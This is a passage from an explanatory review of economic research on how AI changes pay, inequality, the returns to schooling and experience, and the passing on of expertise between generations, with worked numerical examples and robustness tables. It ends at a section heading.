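Suppose AI raises output per worker by 20% and increases the number of workers in a job by 50%. If ε, which measures how strongly demand for the work responds to its price, is 5, the value that Hosseini and Lichtinger use, pay in the job rises by 7%. If ε is 1.57, pay falls by 17%, because a lower price attracts less extra demand. The same AI can therefore raise or lower pay in a job, depending on customer demand.

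### Measuring how hard a job is to enter

To estimate entry requirements, Hosseini and Lichtinger used the O\*NET database, which lists 19,265 tasks in 923 US occupations. They had GPT-5.2 score the expertise each task needs from 1 to 5 and estimate how long a typical adult would need to learn it. The median estimate was about a week for tasks at level 1, one month at level 2, four months at level 3, a year at level 4 and five years at level 5. A job's entry requirement is the average over its tasks.

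They then had GPT-5.2 rate every task again, this time for a person with a capable AI assistant. The share of tasks at level 4 fell from 30% to 8%, and the share at level 1 rose from 6% to 23%. Finally, they removed the 21% of tasks that AI could do almost entirely by itself.

An invented example is a job with four equally important tasks that need 1, 4, 12 and 12 months of training, an average of 7.25. If an AI assistant lowers the training needed for each task by one level, the average drops to 2.3 months. If AI also takes over the easiest task, the average for the remaining three is 3 months. AI assistance therefore lowers the barrier to doing the job, but automating an easy task reverses a little of that drop.

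For the average occupation, AI adds 11% of the workforce to the pool of qualified people. This increase varies a lot between jobs that look equally exposed to AI. For example, AI can automate about 30% of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers, but it takes over expert work such as grading from the teaching assistants and mostly paperwork from the engineers. Engineers also need so much training that few people are close to qualifying. As a result, the pool of potential teaching assistants grows by nearly 30% of the workforce, while the pool of potential engineers hardly grows.

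These figures rest on a language model's ratings of what language models can do, which Hosseini and Lichtinger admit are hard to check. In data on the use of Anthropic's Claude, people tend to hand over the tasks rated as automatable and ask for explanations on the tasks rated as easier with help. That supports the distinction between the two kinds of task, but not the size of the fall in training time.

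The ratings probably also overstate how many people could enter an occupation. AI may cut the months a person needs to learn a task, but a state licensing board can still require the full degree. Averaging across tasks is another weakness, since someone who can do most of a surgeon's tasks still can't work as a surgeon. Hosseini and Lichtinger report similar results, though, when they give the hardest tasks more weight.

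### The predicted change in inequality

The table shows the predicted ratio of pay at the 90th percentile (the level that 90% of workers earn less than) to pay at the 10th. The ratio uses each occupation's average pay, so it leaves out pay differences between people in the same job.

| Effect of AI | 90th percentile pay ÷ 10th percentile pay |
|---|---|
| None | 3.17 |
| Easier entry only | 2.90 |
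| Higher productivity only | 3.88 |
| Both | 3.46 |

Productivity gains widen the pay gap because AI saves the most time in highly expert jobs, which already pay well. Easier entry into skilled jobs narrows the gap. When people leave low-paid jobs for better ones, pay rises in the jobs they leave and falls in the middle and upper-middle of the scale, where they compete with existing workers. Newcomers mostly don't lower pay at the very top, as with the aerospace engineers.

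With easier entry alone, median pay rises by about 8% because many people move up into jobs in the middle of the scale, even though those jobs pay less than before. Someone who stays in one of those jobs, such as an accountant, can therefore earn less.

When both effects operate, inequality rises by about 9%, but this result looks fragile. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that estimates of how easily employers switch between skilled and unskilled workers usually lie between 1.4 and 2, far below their ε of 5. Those estimates measure a slightly different quantity, but a lower ε shrinks the effect of productivity on pay and enlarges the effect of entry, so inequality could fall instead. When they also let firms replace workers with AI in some tasks, the effect on inequality ranges from a strong increase to a decrease, depending on assumptions that are hard to test.

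A second version of their model replaces the single scale of expertise with estimated retraining times between every pair of 94 occupational groups, because a nurse can retrain as a doctor more easily than as a lawyer, even if both jobs need similar amounts of training. AI cuts the average retraining time from 1.15 years to 0.89. Easier switching alone eventually lowers inequality between occupations by about 9%, and roughly four fifths of that happens within nine years. A study done two or three years after ChatGPT's release would therefore probably miss most of this effect.

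### Whom the newcomers compete with

Autor compares two theories, the task model with three skill groups and the assignment model, which differ on who faces the new competition.

In the task model, the middle group does the tasks of medium difficulty. Suppose AI makes this group 50% faster at the easiest tasks, 25% faster at moderately hard ones and no faster at the hardest. The middle group then takes over many tasks from the low-skilled, because it has improved a lot at the tasks on that boundary. It has improved little at the tasks on its boundary with the high-skilled, and may even give up some of its hardest tasks to them because its time is now worth more on easier work. Most of the competition falls on the low-skilled, who can end up worse off, as in the earlier worked example.

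The assignment model covers work that people can't divide among themselves. Suppose one client has a large case, another has a small one, and each needs a single lawyer throughout. Each point of a lawyer's skill is worth $3,000 on the large case and $1,000 on the small one. The best lawyer has a skill of 10 and the second-best has 6, so the best lawyer gets the large case. The best lawyer is worth $12,000 more than the second-best to the client with the large case and $4,000 more to the client with the small one, so the best lawyer's premium is between those amounts.

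Now AI raises the second lawyer's skill to 9. The work on both cases together is worth $39,000 instead of $36,000, but here the best lawyer faces the added competition, so their premium drops to between $1,000 and $3,000.

Which theory fits depends partly on how easily workers can divide the work. A company can split a day's customer emails among its staff, but a patient usually wants one surgeon to do the whole operation.

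In the task model, the people at the top can also lose work to the middle group. Autor points out that the middle group would gain more if a technology improved its work most on harder tasks. Nurse practitioners, for example, took work from doctors because their extra training prepared them for diagnosis and prescribing. His hope for the middle class therefore depends on which tasks AI helps people with. A paralegal could take work from lawyers with an assistant that helps with legal judgment, but one that speeds up routine emails mostly threatens less skilled workers.

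### Forecasts for the whole labour market

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, forecast a large fall in inequality. They estimated their model from a survey that has followed the same Americans since 1979, recording their test scores, jobs and pay. In the model, workers have five kinds of skill: manual, maths, social, technical and verbal. They build these skills by doing tasks somewhat too hard for them.

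AI can change a task in three ways. It can save time for everyone who does the task, do the task on its own, or lower the skill the task requires, which Althoff and Reichardt call simplification. They used language models to rate tasks. In their moderate scenario, AI saves 25% of working time on average and can do 22% of tasks alone. The most common change in a task's skill requirement is a drop of one step on a seven-step scale.

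Simplification helps weaker workers most because productivity falls faster the further a worker is below a task's requirement. Someone one step short in one skill is estimated to be about 4% less productive at the task, and someone two steps short about 16% less. If AI lowers the requirement by one step, the person who was two steps short becomes about 14% more productive, the person who was one step short gains about 4%, and a fully qualified person gains nothing.

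In the moderate scenario, average pay rises by 28% and the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles of pay falls by 24%. The ratio falls by 13% if AI progresses slowly and by 33% if it progresses rapidly. Time savings account for most of the rise in average pay. Simplification slightly lowers average pay, because people learn less when their tasks are easier, but without it inequality would rise a little instead of falling.

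The forecast for average pay is less robust than the forecast for inequality. The average gain was 21% in an earlier version of the paper, according to Fox Business' *AI raises average wages by 21%*. More importantly, the 28% gain is based on the assumption that everybody uses AI. When Althoff and Reichardt include adoption costs, which are highest for less skilled workers, average pay rises by only 0.3%, though inequality still falls by 15%.

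They have some evidence that simplification is happening. They measured the expertise in US job advertisements by the rarity of their words, much as Autor and Thompson did with job descriptions. Occupations with more predicted simplification showed no unusual trend before 2022, but their advertisements have used less specialised language since. By early 2026, one standard deviation more predicted simplification went with a fall of 0.4 standard deviations in measured expertise. This is a useful test, though ChatGPT also changed how people write advertisements, and plainer wording doesn't prove that employers hire less qualified people or pay them less.

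Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, get a similar result for inequality without simplification. In their model, people differ in how good they are at each task, and AI automates some of a job's tasks, which makes the remaining ones matter more. Freund and Mann predict that moderate exposure to AI benefits workers on average, high exposure harms them, and low earners gain more than high earners.

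Averages miss much of what happens in their model, because AI can raise one worker's pay and lower another's in the same job. As an invented example, suppose a unit of office work takes one file and one customer call. One clerk needs 15 minutes for the file and 30 for the call, and another needs 30 for the file and 15 for the call. Both take 45 minutes, so they earn the same. If AI does the files, the first clerk takes 30 minutes and the second takes 15. If competition then halves the price of a unit, the first clerk's hourly pay falls by 25% and the second clerk's rises by 50%, even though their jobs were equally exposed to AI and they were equally productive before.

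In the 2025 version of the paper, Freund and Mann found this pattern in office and administrative work. People who specialise in processing information leave and lose pay, while people who specialise in customers and coordination stay and earn more.

The three forecasts differ mainly in these assumptions:

| | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Althoff and Reichardt | Freund and Mann |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Saves time, lowers entry requirements | Saves time, automates tasks, lowers skill requirements | Automates tasks |
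| Who can do a job | Only people above its requirement | Anyone, but less well if underqualified | Anyone, depending on skill at each task |
| Pay gaps within a job | Left out | Included | Included |
| Predicted inequality | Rises | Falls | Low earners gain more |

Different values of ε explain part of the gap between the first two. Althoff and Reichardt set it at 1.57, the midpoint of two earlier estimates for substitution between occupations. If AI makes one job 10% more productive than another and nobody moves, the job's relative pay rises by about 3.5% at their value and by 8% at Hosseini and Lichtinger's value of 5. Bigger productivity gains for well-paid experts therefore widen inequality much less in Althoff and Reichardt's model. They also count the narrowing of pay gaps between colleagues, which Hosseini and Lichtinger's model cannot show.

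Automating tasks barely changes relative pay in Althoff and Reichardt's model, but it drives the results in Freund and Mann's. One likely reason is how they measure skill. Althoff and Reichardt start from test scores in five broad areas, so two clerks with the same scores and careers look the same. Freund and Mann infer people's skills from their pay and choice of jobs, which allows for more specialisation that tests don't measure. If people are as specialised as Freund and Mann estimate, a model based on broad test scores will miss many of the individual winners and losers.

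### Five kinds of technological change

Expertise leveling is one of five kinds of technological change that Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish by their effect on workers. Most of their examples come from an electrician's work.

| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their current tasks | Electric cable stripper | Up or down | Unclear |
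| Makes existing machines better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Unclear |
| Automates tasks | Robot that installs cable | Down | No |
| Levels expertise | Pulse oximeter | Up for entrants, often down for incumbents | Unclear |
| Creates new tasks | Ethernet, fibre optics | Up | Yes |

Even a tool that makes workers more productive can lower their pay if the price of their work falls faster than their output rises. As in the task model, automation lowers workers' share of income and new tasks raise it. Letting more people do a skilled job could move that share either way.

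Acemoglu and colleagues regard only new tasks as clearly good for workers, because nobody yet earns a living from them. In one of their hypothetical examples, a tool trains aircraft mechanics to repair spacecraft, and there are almost no existing spacecraft mechanics for the trainees to undercut. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that this advantage is temporary, because a later version of the tool could make it easier for others to compete with the trainees once they are established.

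Real products can also fit more than one category. The adviser for aircraft mechanics described earlier creates new work for experienced mechanics by letting them tackle rare faults, and it levels by letting novices do what only experienced mechanics used to do. A firm can use the same software mainly for either purpose, so the classification describes uses of AI better than products.

### New work as a counterweight

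New work is the main reason leveling and automation have not steadily reduced the value of expertise over the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 were employed in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

Adding jobs doesn't necessarily create new work. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery. Many had new titles, but they paid little because most people could learn them quickly.

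Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller (2026) tested whether new work pays more because it needs scarce expertise. They used US census records from 1940 and 1950 and survey data from 2011 to 2023, in which people describe their occupations in their own words. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of US workers in the recent data did kinds of work introduced since 1970. These workers earned more than similar people in older kinds of work, and the premium was larger for newer work.

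The premium shrinks as the work ages, which fits the explanation that it comes from scarcity and that more people gradually learn the skills. It was four times as large for new work linked to technology as for new work that came from changing tastes, incomes or demographics, such as conference planning. Part of the premium could still reflect talent that the data do not record, since ambitious people may enter new fields sooner. The premium's decline doesn't rule this out, because the most ambitious people may also be the first to move on.

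Better causal evidence comes from the Second World War, when the US government commissioned large factories. In 1940, the share of employment in new work was no different in counties that would get a plant than in similar counties. By 1950, it was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, and the effect was about twice as large in manufacturing. The overall effect is small, but it suggests that governments can encourage new work.

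New work often goes to people other than those who lose their old work. Workers under 30 and people with more education are the most likely to hold it. From 1940 to 1980, much of it was in factories and offices, so it replaced the middle-paid work that machines were taking over. Acemoglu and colleagues report that since 1980 it has shifted towards professional, technical and managerial jobs. New work for people without degrees is now more often in health and personal services, which tend to pay less.

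The data end in 2023, too early to show how much new expert work AI is creating. Autor wrote in 2024 that automation had recently been outpacing the creation of new work. AI could widen that gap if it learns new tasks soon after they appear, because new work pays a premium only while few people or machines can do it.

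## AI and the returns to schooling and experience

New work stops paying a premium once many people can do it, and knowledge can lose its premium the same way if a machine makes it plentiful. Much of what people learn in school or university is codified knowledge, which a chatbot can supply to anyone. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, argue that AI lowers the return to schooling and raises the return to the first years of practice.

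### Schooling and practice as separate inputs

In the hierarchy models, a person has one level of knowledge. In this model, a worker has codified knowledge *E* from schooling and tacit knowledge *T* from experience. AI adds an amount *M* of codified knowledge, which works just as well as the worker's own:

output = *F*(*E* + *M*, *T*)

Within an occupation, pay is proportional to output. AI may also raise or lower pay for everyone in the occupation, but the model explains only the differences in pay between workers.

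Suppose one tax clerk knows 10 rules and a better-schooled colleague knows 20. If AI gives each of them 10 more, they have 20 and 30. Both know more than before, but the colleague's lead has shrunk from double to half as much again. In general:

return to schooling = λ × θ × *E*/(*E* + *M*)

Here λ is the percentage by which a year of schooling raises *E*, and θ is the percentage by which output rises when codified knowledge rises by 1%. The last term is the worker's own part of the codified knowledge, and AI shrinks it.

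For experience, the formula is:

return to experience = (1 − θ) × *g* − *d*

A year of practice raises tacit knowledge by *g*, which is largest early in a career because people learn fastest then. The loss *d* comes from skills tied to old routines, such as knowing the quirks of a filing system that AI replaces. If the two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning that more of one can't easily make up for a lack of the other, cheap codified knowledge makes tacit knowledge the bottleneck, so θ falls and 1 − θ rises.

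For example, suppose output is 2*ZT*/(*Z* + *T*), where *Z* is *E* + *M*. The two kinds of knowledge are then complements, and θ = *T*/(*Z* + *T*). Suppose also that *E* and *T* are both 1, λ is 15%, and AI adds 0.25 units of codified knowledge and makes *d* equal to 0.2 points a year.

| Return to one more year of | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | 7.5% | 5.3% |
| Experience, early career (*g* = 9%) | 4.5% | 4.8% |
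| Experience, late career (*g* = 1.8%) | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Early in a career, the gain from complementarity outweighs the loss on old routines, but later it does not. Even without complementarity, with θ remaining at one half, the return to schooling would have dropped to 6.0%, and the return to experience would have fallen throughout the career. The worker's output rises by 11% in the example, so a lower return to schooling does not have to mean lower pay for graduates.

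### The test

Levy Yeyati and colleagues used earnings from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, from January 2018 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by an index of exposure to AI that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021, before ChatGPT, and compared the most exposed quarter with the least exposed quarter. The most exposed quarter includes software developers, accountants and secretaries, and the least exposed includes truck drivers, cleaners and waiters. The sample has 315,930 observations.

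The method applies difference-in-differences to the returns to schooling and experience instead of to pay itself. It tests whether pay gaps between people with different schooling and experience in the same occupation changed more in AI-exposed occupations than in others after November 2022.

The return to a year of schooling fell from 7.5 to 6.9 log points in exposed occupations and stayed at 1.7 in the others, a difference of about 0.55 between the two changes. The return to a year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people three years out of school, barely changed at fifteen years, and fell by 0.12 at twenty-five.

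A worker in an exposed occupation with 16 years of schooling and 15 years of experience has an estimated pay loss of 3.2 log points. This is relative to what they would have earned if pay had moved as it did in less exposed occupations. If they would otherwise have earned $40 an hour, roughly the typical rate in exposed jobs, the loss is $1.24 an hour, or about $2,500 over a 2,000-hour year. The margin of error is about $1,200 to $3,700 a year. The estimated loss for a colleague with 12 years of schooling is only about 1 log point.

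Levy Yeyati and colleagues say that the changes favour less experienced workers, which is easy to misread. If early years of experience pay more, the gap between a beginner and someone with ten years' practice gets wider. Their estimates imply roughly these changes in pay for people with 16 years of schooling:

| Years of experience | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in pay (log points) | −5.9 | −4.5 | −3.2 | −3.5 | −5.6 |

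Beginners and people close to retirement lose the most. The estimates for these two groups are also the least certain, because they depend on the shape of the fitted curve.

### How well the results hold up

Levy Yeyati and colleagues reran the analysis in many ways. An asterisk in the table marks an estimate that chance could easily explain.

| Version | Schooling | Experience, 3 years | Experience, 25 years |
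|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.55 | +0.26 | −0.12 |
| Pretend ChatGPT came out in January 2020 | −0.02\* | −0.06\* | +0.06\* |
| Leave out computer and maths jobs | −0.49 | +0.28 | −0.11 |
| Let each occupation have its own returns | −0.58 | +0.26 | −0.11 |
| Apply one cap on recorded pay in all years | −0.53 | +0.25 | −0.12 |
| Take capped pay at the value the Census assigns | −0.09\* | +0.40 | −0.10 |
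| Compare the two least exposed quarters | −0.49 | +0.03\* | −0.01\* |
| Use the Eloundou exposure index | −0.42 | +0.06\* | −0.09 |
| Use exposure to language models only | −0.14\* | +0.33 | −0.10 |
| Use exposure to image generation only | −0.70 | +0.14\* | −0.17 |

A placebo test with a false release date in 2020 shows no effect, which suggests that the pandemic did not cause the pattern. Leaving out computer jobs changes the results little, so layoffs at technology firms did not cause it either.

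The cap on recorded pay is a bigger problem. To protect privacy, the survey does not publish the exact pay of very high earners, who make up 11.5% of the exposed group and under 1% of the other. Since April 2023, the Census Bureau has replaced these workers' pay with a single monthly average. When the researchers treat that average as each worker's actual pay, the fall in the return to schooling nearly disappears. They consider this a deliberately harsh check because it erases all pay differences among top earners. Their preferred method treats the capped amount as a minimum and assumes that the log of pay follows a bell curve. The result holds when they apply one cap in all years, so the rule change did not create it, but it still relies on the bell-curve assumption about top earners.

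The comparison between the two least exposed quarters is also a problem for the main estimate, because it shows almost the same fall in the return to schooling. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that the gap between those quarters was already narrowing before ChatGPT, whereas the main comparison shows no such trend. That is a reasonable reply, but it implies returns to schooling can fall this much for reasons unrelated to AI.

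The timing doesn't fit neatly either. Relative to the year before the release, the return to schooling was 0.91 log points lower in the first year after it, then 0.35, 0.12 and 1.01 lower. The two middle estimates are indistinguishable from zero, although AI was improving and spreading throughout.

Perhaps the oddest result is that exposure to image generation accounts for the fall in the return to schooling, while there is little sign of a fall with exposure to language models. If AI lowers the return by supplying textbook knowledge, language models should matter most. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory because the two exposure measures overlap a lot.

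The rise in the return to early experience holds under every method of handling capped pay, but it disappears when exposure is measured with the Eloundou index and becomes imprecise with more flexible curves. The evidence for the late-career fall is weaker still, because there are signs of a trend before the release. This looks like moderate evidence that pay gaps changed in exposed occupations after 2022, and weaker evidence that AI caused the change by supplying codified knowledge.

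### Other ways to get the same pattern

The survey does not ask how long people have done any kind of work, so experience is calculated as age minus years of schooling minus six. A parent who spent ten years at home therefore counts as having worked throughout. Similarly, a literature degree counts the same as an engineering degree. A degree may also raise earnings partly because it signals ability to employers. If AI changed how employers judge applicants, the return to schooling could fall even though the knowledge was as useful as before.

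The mix of workers may also have changed. Firms in exposed fields seem to be hiring fewer beginners, and those they still hire may be better than average. If firms now hire people with less schooling only when they are exceptionally able, the pay gap between them and workers with more schooling shrinks, even if nobody's schooling has lost value.

The effect of selection on the return to experience is harder to predict. Better beginners would earn more from the start, which by itself would make early experience look less valuable. Selection could still explain the observed rise if the beginners firms choose also learn faster, or if weaker ones drop out within a few years. Average schooling did not change noticeably in exposed occupations relative to other occupations, but the survey records each person's pay at most twice, a year apart, so it cannot show who dropped out.

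Rising interest rates could have contributed by changing whom firms hire. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment through mid-2025 may be due to monetary policy. But interest rates could explain the results on pay only if they changed the rewards for schooling and experience within an occupation, not just its general level of pay.

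### The graduate premium

The hourly pay gap between graduates and people without a degree has narrowed across the US economy. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín found that graduates earned 87% more in 2022 but 78% more in 2026, according to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree* (2026). After inflation, graduates' pay fell by about 2% and non-graduates' pay rose by about 3.3%.

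By one estimate, AI accounts for roughly 28% of the fall in the graduate pay premium. The average graduate's occupation scored 0.473 on the Eloundou index of AI exposure in 2022, against 0.302 for other workers. Full exposure, compared with none, was associated with a fall in pay of about 8.6 log points by 2026. Multiplying that by the 0.171 gap in exposure gives about 1.5 log points, out of a total fall in the premium of 5.1.

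This is a correlation, as they acknowledge in the abstract, which Marginal Revolution reproduced in *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted it, does not think AI is driving the change.

The college wage premium stopped growing long before ChatGPT, which is good reason to doubt that AI is the main cause of its stagnation. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium?*, American college graduates earned 39% more than people with only a high school degree in 1980 and 79% more in 2000, and the gap has been roughly flat since. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, attribute the stagnation mainly to slower growth in demand for graduates.

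Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, offer an explanation for this. New technologies need skilled people at first but fewer as the technologies age, and the flow of new technologies slowed in the 2000s. In their model, the skill premium starts to fall in the 2010s even without AI.

The speed of the change since 2022 seems new. Azar and his coauthors estimate that demand for graduates relative to other workers has fallen every year since then, the only sustained fall in a series that starts in 1914.

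Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a working paper by Absawy (2026), which combines the same survey with measures of AI exposure and finds that the education premium rose rather than fell. They suspect that the new Census rule inflated the recorded pay of top earners, many of them graduates. That is unlikely to fully explain the difference, because taking the new figures at face value in their own data removes the fall without producing a clear rise.

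New graduates may have lost more than these averages suggest. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial earnings fell by 13% for new graduates of the most AI-exposed majors, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Levy Yeyati and colleagues compare people within an occupation, so they would miss much of the loss from such moves.

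### The experience premium

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) also suggests that experience has become more valuable in work exposed to AI. It compares starting pay for new positions at the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure in knowledge-intensive industries such as finance and information. By 2026, pay in the more exposed jobs had fallen relative to the less exposed by about 7.5% at junior level and 3.2% at mid-level, with no clear change at senior level. Much of the pay data is imputed from job titles, locations and other characteristics, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

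In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Dallas Fed economist Scott Davis measures the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners, in 205 occupations. The median premium is 40%, and premiums range from under 10% for fast-food cooks to over 100% for lawyers. In occupations with no premium, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with wage growth about 0.28 percentage points slower. There was no clear effect at the median premium, and wage growth was about 0.2 points faster at the 90th percentile of premiums.

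Davis explains this with the expertise model, much as Autor and Thompson do for junior and senior software engineers. In this account, tasks that require textbook knowledge are the expert part of a beginner's job but the inexpert part of a veteran's.

Neither study finds the late-career decline that Levy Yeyati and colleagues report, which may be because the studies measure experience differently. Someone who left school 25 years ago but holds a junior post counts as highly experienced in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' study and as junior in Azar and colleagues'. Azar and colleagues found that pay for junior positions fell even among workers over 40, so part of the late-career decline could come from older people in junior jobs rather than from veterans whose skills became obsolete.

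### Which kind of knowledge does AI supply?

Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume that AI supplies codified knowledge, while Ide and Talamàs assume it supplies tacit knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) also assume that AI supplies context-specific knowledge, which people would otherwise gain by practice.

This choice can reverse the predictions. If AI in the earlier illustration adds 0.25 units of tacit knowledge instead of codified knowledge, the return to schooling rises from 7.5% to 8.3%, and the return to early experience falls from 4.5% to 3.2%, even before counting any loss on old routines.

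Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that their results favour the codified version. If knowledge in Ide and Talamàs's model means experience, AI that only advises should flatten pay across the whole career, which fits the late-career fall but not the early rise. Their argument leaves out autonomous AI, which can hurt the least knowledgeable. *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025), in IESE business school's magazine, uses the autonomous version of the model to explain the fall in junior pay. That version fits beginners' losses but not late-career ones, and no version of the model gives schooling a separate price.

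The trials give mixed evidence on whether AI substitutes for schooling or experience. In the Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues, AI narrowed the gap between schooling levels, as we would expect if it supplies what schools teach. In the customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, it seems to have replaced months of practice instead.

AI's effect on the return to early experience may depend on how much expert work is recorded, since AI can learn tacit skills only from such records. A support centre stores thousands of chats by its best agents, while a negotiator's sense of when to stop talking is rarely recorded. A direct test would compare occupations with similar schooling but different amounts of recorded expert work. The return to early experience should fall where much of that work is recorded and rise where little is.

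Some of the data needed for such a test exist. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal 2025) used language models to score about 19,000 job tasks separately for tacit knowledge and for how much data exists to train AI on them. It found that tasks needing more tacit knowledge tend to be in better-paid jobs. The scores are AI's judgments, and they describe the tasks, not what AI contributes to them. To run the test, researchers would have to combine the scores with records of what people use AI for and with data that follow the same workers as they gain experience.

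A trial could show more clearly whether AI supplies codified or tacit knowledge by randomly assigning access to it among recent graduates and experienced workers without degrees who do the same job. The experienced workers should gain more if AI supplies codified knowledge, and the graduates should gain more if it supplies tacit knowledge. The answer could also change over time, because firms now record more of their work and can train AI on it, so AI may later supply skills that people can learn today only through practice.

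## How AI changes the training of future experts

Most people start to gain tacit knowledge by doing simple, paid work. If AI does that work, beginners may lose the chance to learn, and the economy may later run short of experts. Most of the models described so far cannot show this because they treat people's knowledge as given. In newer models, the use of AI changes what people know in later periods.

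### Learning beside an expert

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models a career as two stages, beginner and expert. An expert runs a project with many routine tasks, which beginners or machines carry out. In the June 2026 version of the model, skill passes on only when beginners work for an expert. They pick up that expert's skill and have it themselves a generation later.

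Beginners are scarce, so not every expert can staff a project. Suppose there are as many beginners as experts and each project needs four beginners. Only the top quarter of experts can then staff a project, and they train the whole next generation. If machines take over half of the beginners' work, each project needs only two beginners, and the top half of experts can staff one. Output rises immediately, but half of the beginners now learn from experts in the second-highest quarter, who previously trained nobody.

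In the long run, skill and output grow by a factor of *b*^δ each generation, where *b* is the number of beginners per project and δ measures how far the very best experts are ahead of the rest. The table sets δ at 1/2 and assumes that machines are free and work exactly as well as beginners.

| Generation | Output, four beginners per project | Output, two beginners per project |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.41 |
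| Second | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Third | 4.00 | 2.83 |
| Fourth | 8.00 | 4.00 |

Automation raises output by 41% at first and halves it by the fourth generation. Ide proves that automation lowers total welfare if people give enough weight to the future, and raises it otherwise.

Today's experts gain as a group, because machines make their projects more productive and let more experts run one. Today's beginners don't lose either. In the example, the least they can earn over a lifetime rises by 41%, because beginners are still scarce and everyone has a job. The losses fall on later generations, who inherit less skill, so this version cannot explain why firms might hire fewer beginners. In the September 2025 version, beginners lose work and learn less because they meet fewer experts.

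Two things could prevent the loss. If machines let each expert run two projects with two beginners on each, they still train four people. New kinds of work that beginners do better than machines would also increase the number of beginners per expert.

Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues (2026) as evidence that working near experts matters. Using office closures and later return-to-office rules at a large US firm, they found that young software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback, later wrote better code and were more likely to be hired away by other employers.

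### Why contracts do not solve the problem

In the model, beginners accept low wages because working beside an expert is so valuable to them, and the best experts pay them nothing. Even then, an expert may prefer machines. Suppose an expert's project brings in $1 million when machines do the routine work and $900,000 when beginners do it. Using beginners loses the expert $100,000 in revenue, even if they work for free, so the expert chooses machines unless they cost more than that.

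The beginners would have to pay the expert, but they have no savings and can't easily borrow because a bank cannot repossess a skill. A court also cannot check whether an expert taught the skill. In the 2025 version, Ide finds that firms would automate too much even if beginners could pay, because experts cannot capture the full value of what they teach. Some of that value probably goes to people whom today's beginners will train decades later.

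In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano explains the economist Gary Becker's argument that a firm won't pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the trained worker. Firms get around this by giving juniors work that earns money while they learn. For example, a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour.

### How large the loss might be

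In the September 2025 version, Ide estimated how much annual growth in output per person would fall, in percentage points:

loss = 100 × (1 + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *a* × *x*^(1/δ))^(δ/*T*)]

Here *g* is growth before AI (2% a year), *a* is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over, and *x* is the share of growth that comes from passing on skills, which Ide puts at 65%. *T* is the length of each career stage, 20 years, and δ is again 1/2. Ide combined the results with other economists' forecasts of AI's one-off productivity gain, assuming that AI takes over the tasks in 2035.

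| Entry-level tasks automated | One-off gain | Fall in annual growth | Gain used up by | Output in 2100, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71% | 0.05 points | 2050 | −2.72% |
| 30% | 7% | 0.35 points | 2055 | −14.15% |

Ide calls this an illustration, not a forecast, and the inputs are rough. He got the 65% by averaging two estimates of how much growth comes from foreign know-how and doubling the result to allow for know-how from home. If δ is 0.28, as in another study, the larger loss drops from 0.35 to about 0.10 points.

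The estimate also assumes that the entry-level work never comes back and that AI contributes no new ideas. If new junior jobs appear after 20 years, growth recovers, and output ends up 0.36% below the no-AI path in the first scenario and 0.01% below in the second. The main text of the June 2026 version no longer includes the estimate.

### Co-pilots help today's experts and discourage tomorrow's

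The 2025 version adds AI that advises experts. An expert less skilled than the AI can pay a fee and work at the AI's level, while a more skilled expert gains nothing. This helps people who failed to learn enough as beginners. If human skill stops passing from one generation to the next, output settles at the AI's level instead of the much lower level of an untrained person.

However, AI advice also makes learning less worthwhile. Suppose someone would reach a skill of 5 with little effort and 8 with hard training. Without AI, the training adds 3. With free access to an AI with a skill of 6, it adds only 2. In Ide's model, an economy that would otherwise have kept passing on skills can therefore stop doing so once AI co-pilots arrive.

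This result depends on beginners being unable to learn from the AI. Ide assumes that the AI doesn't explain its reasoning, so a beginner who watches an expert use it learns only to ask the AI. If the AI could explain its reasoning fully, the first generation would learn its skill and pass it on like any other. He notes that AI companies may not want the AI to do this, because customers who learn from the product need it less.

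Co-pilots raise the pay of today's weaker experts, and would do the same for tomorrow's if AI kept improving faster than people could pass on skills. The worst outcome is that AI improves quickly, people stop training as a result, and AI then stops improving.

### Apprentices who pay with simple work

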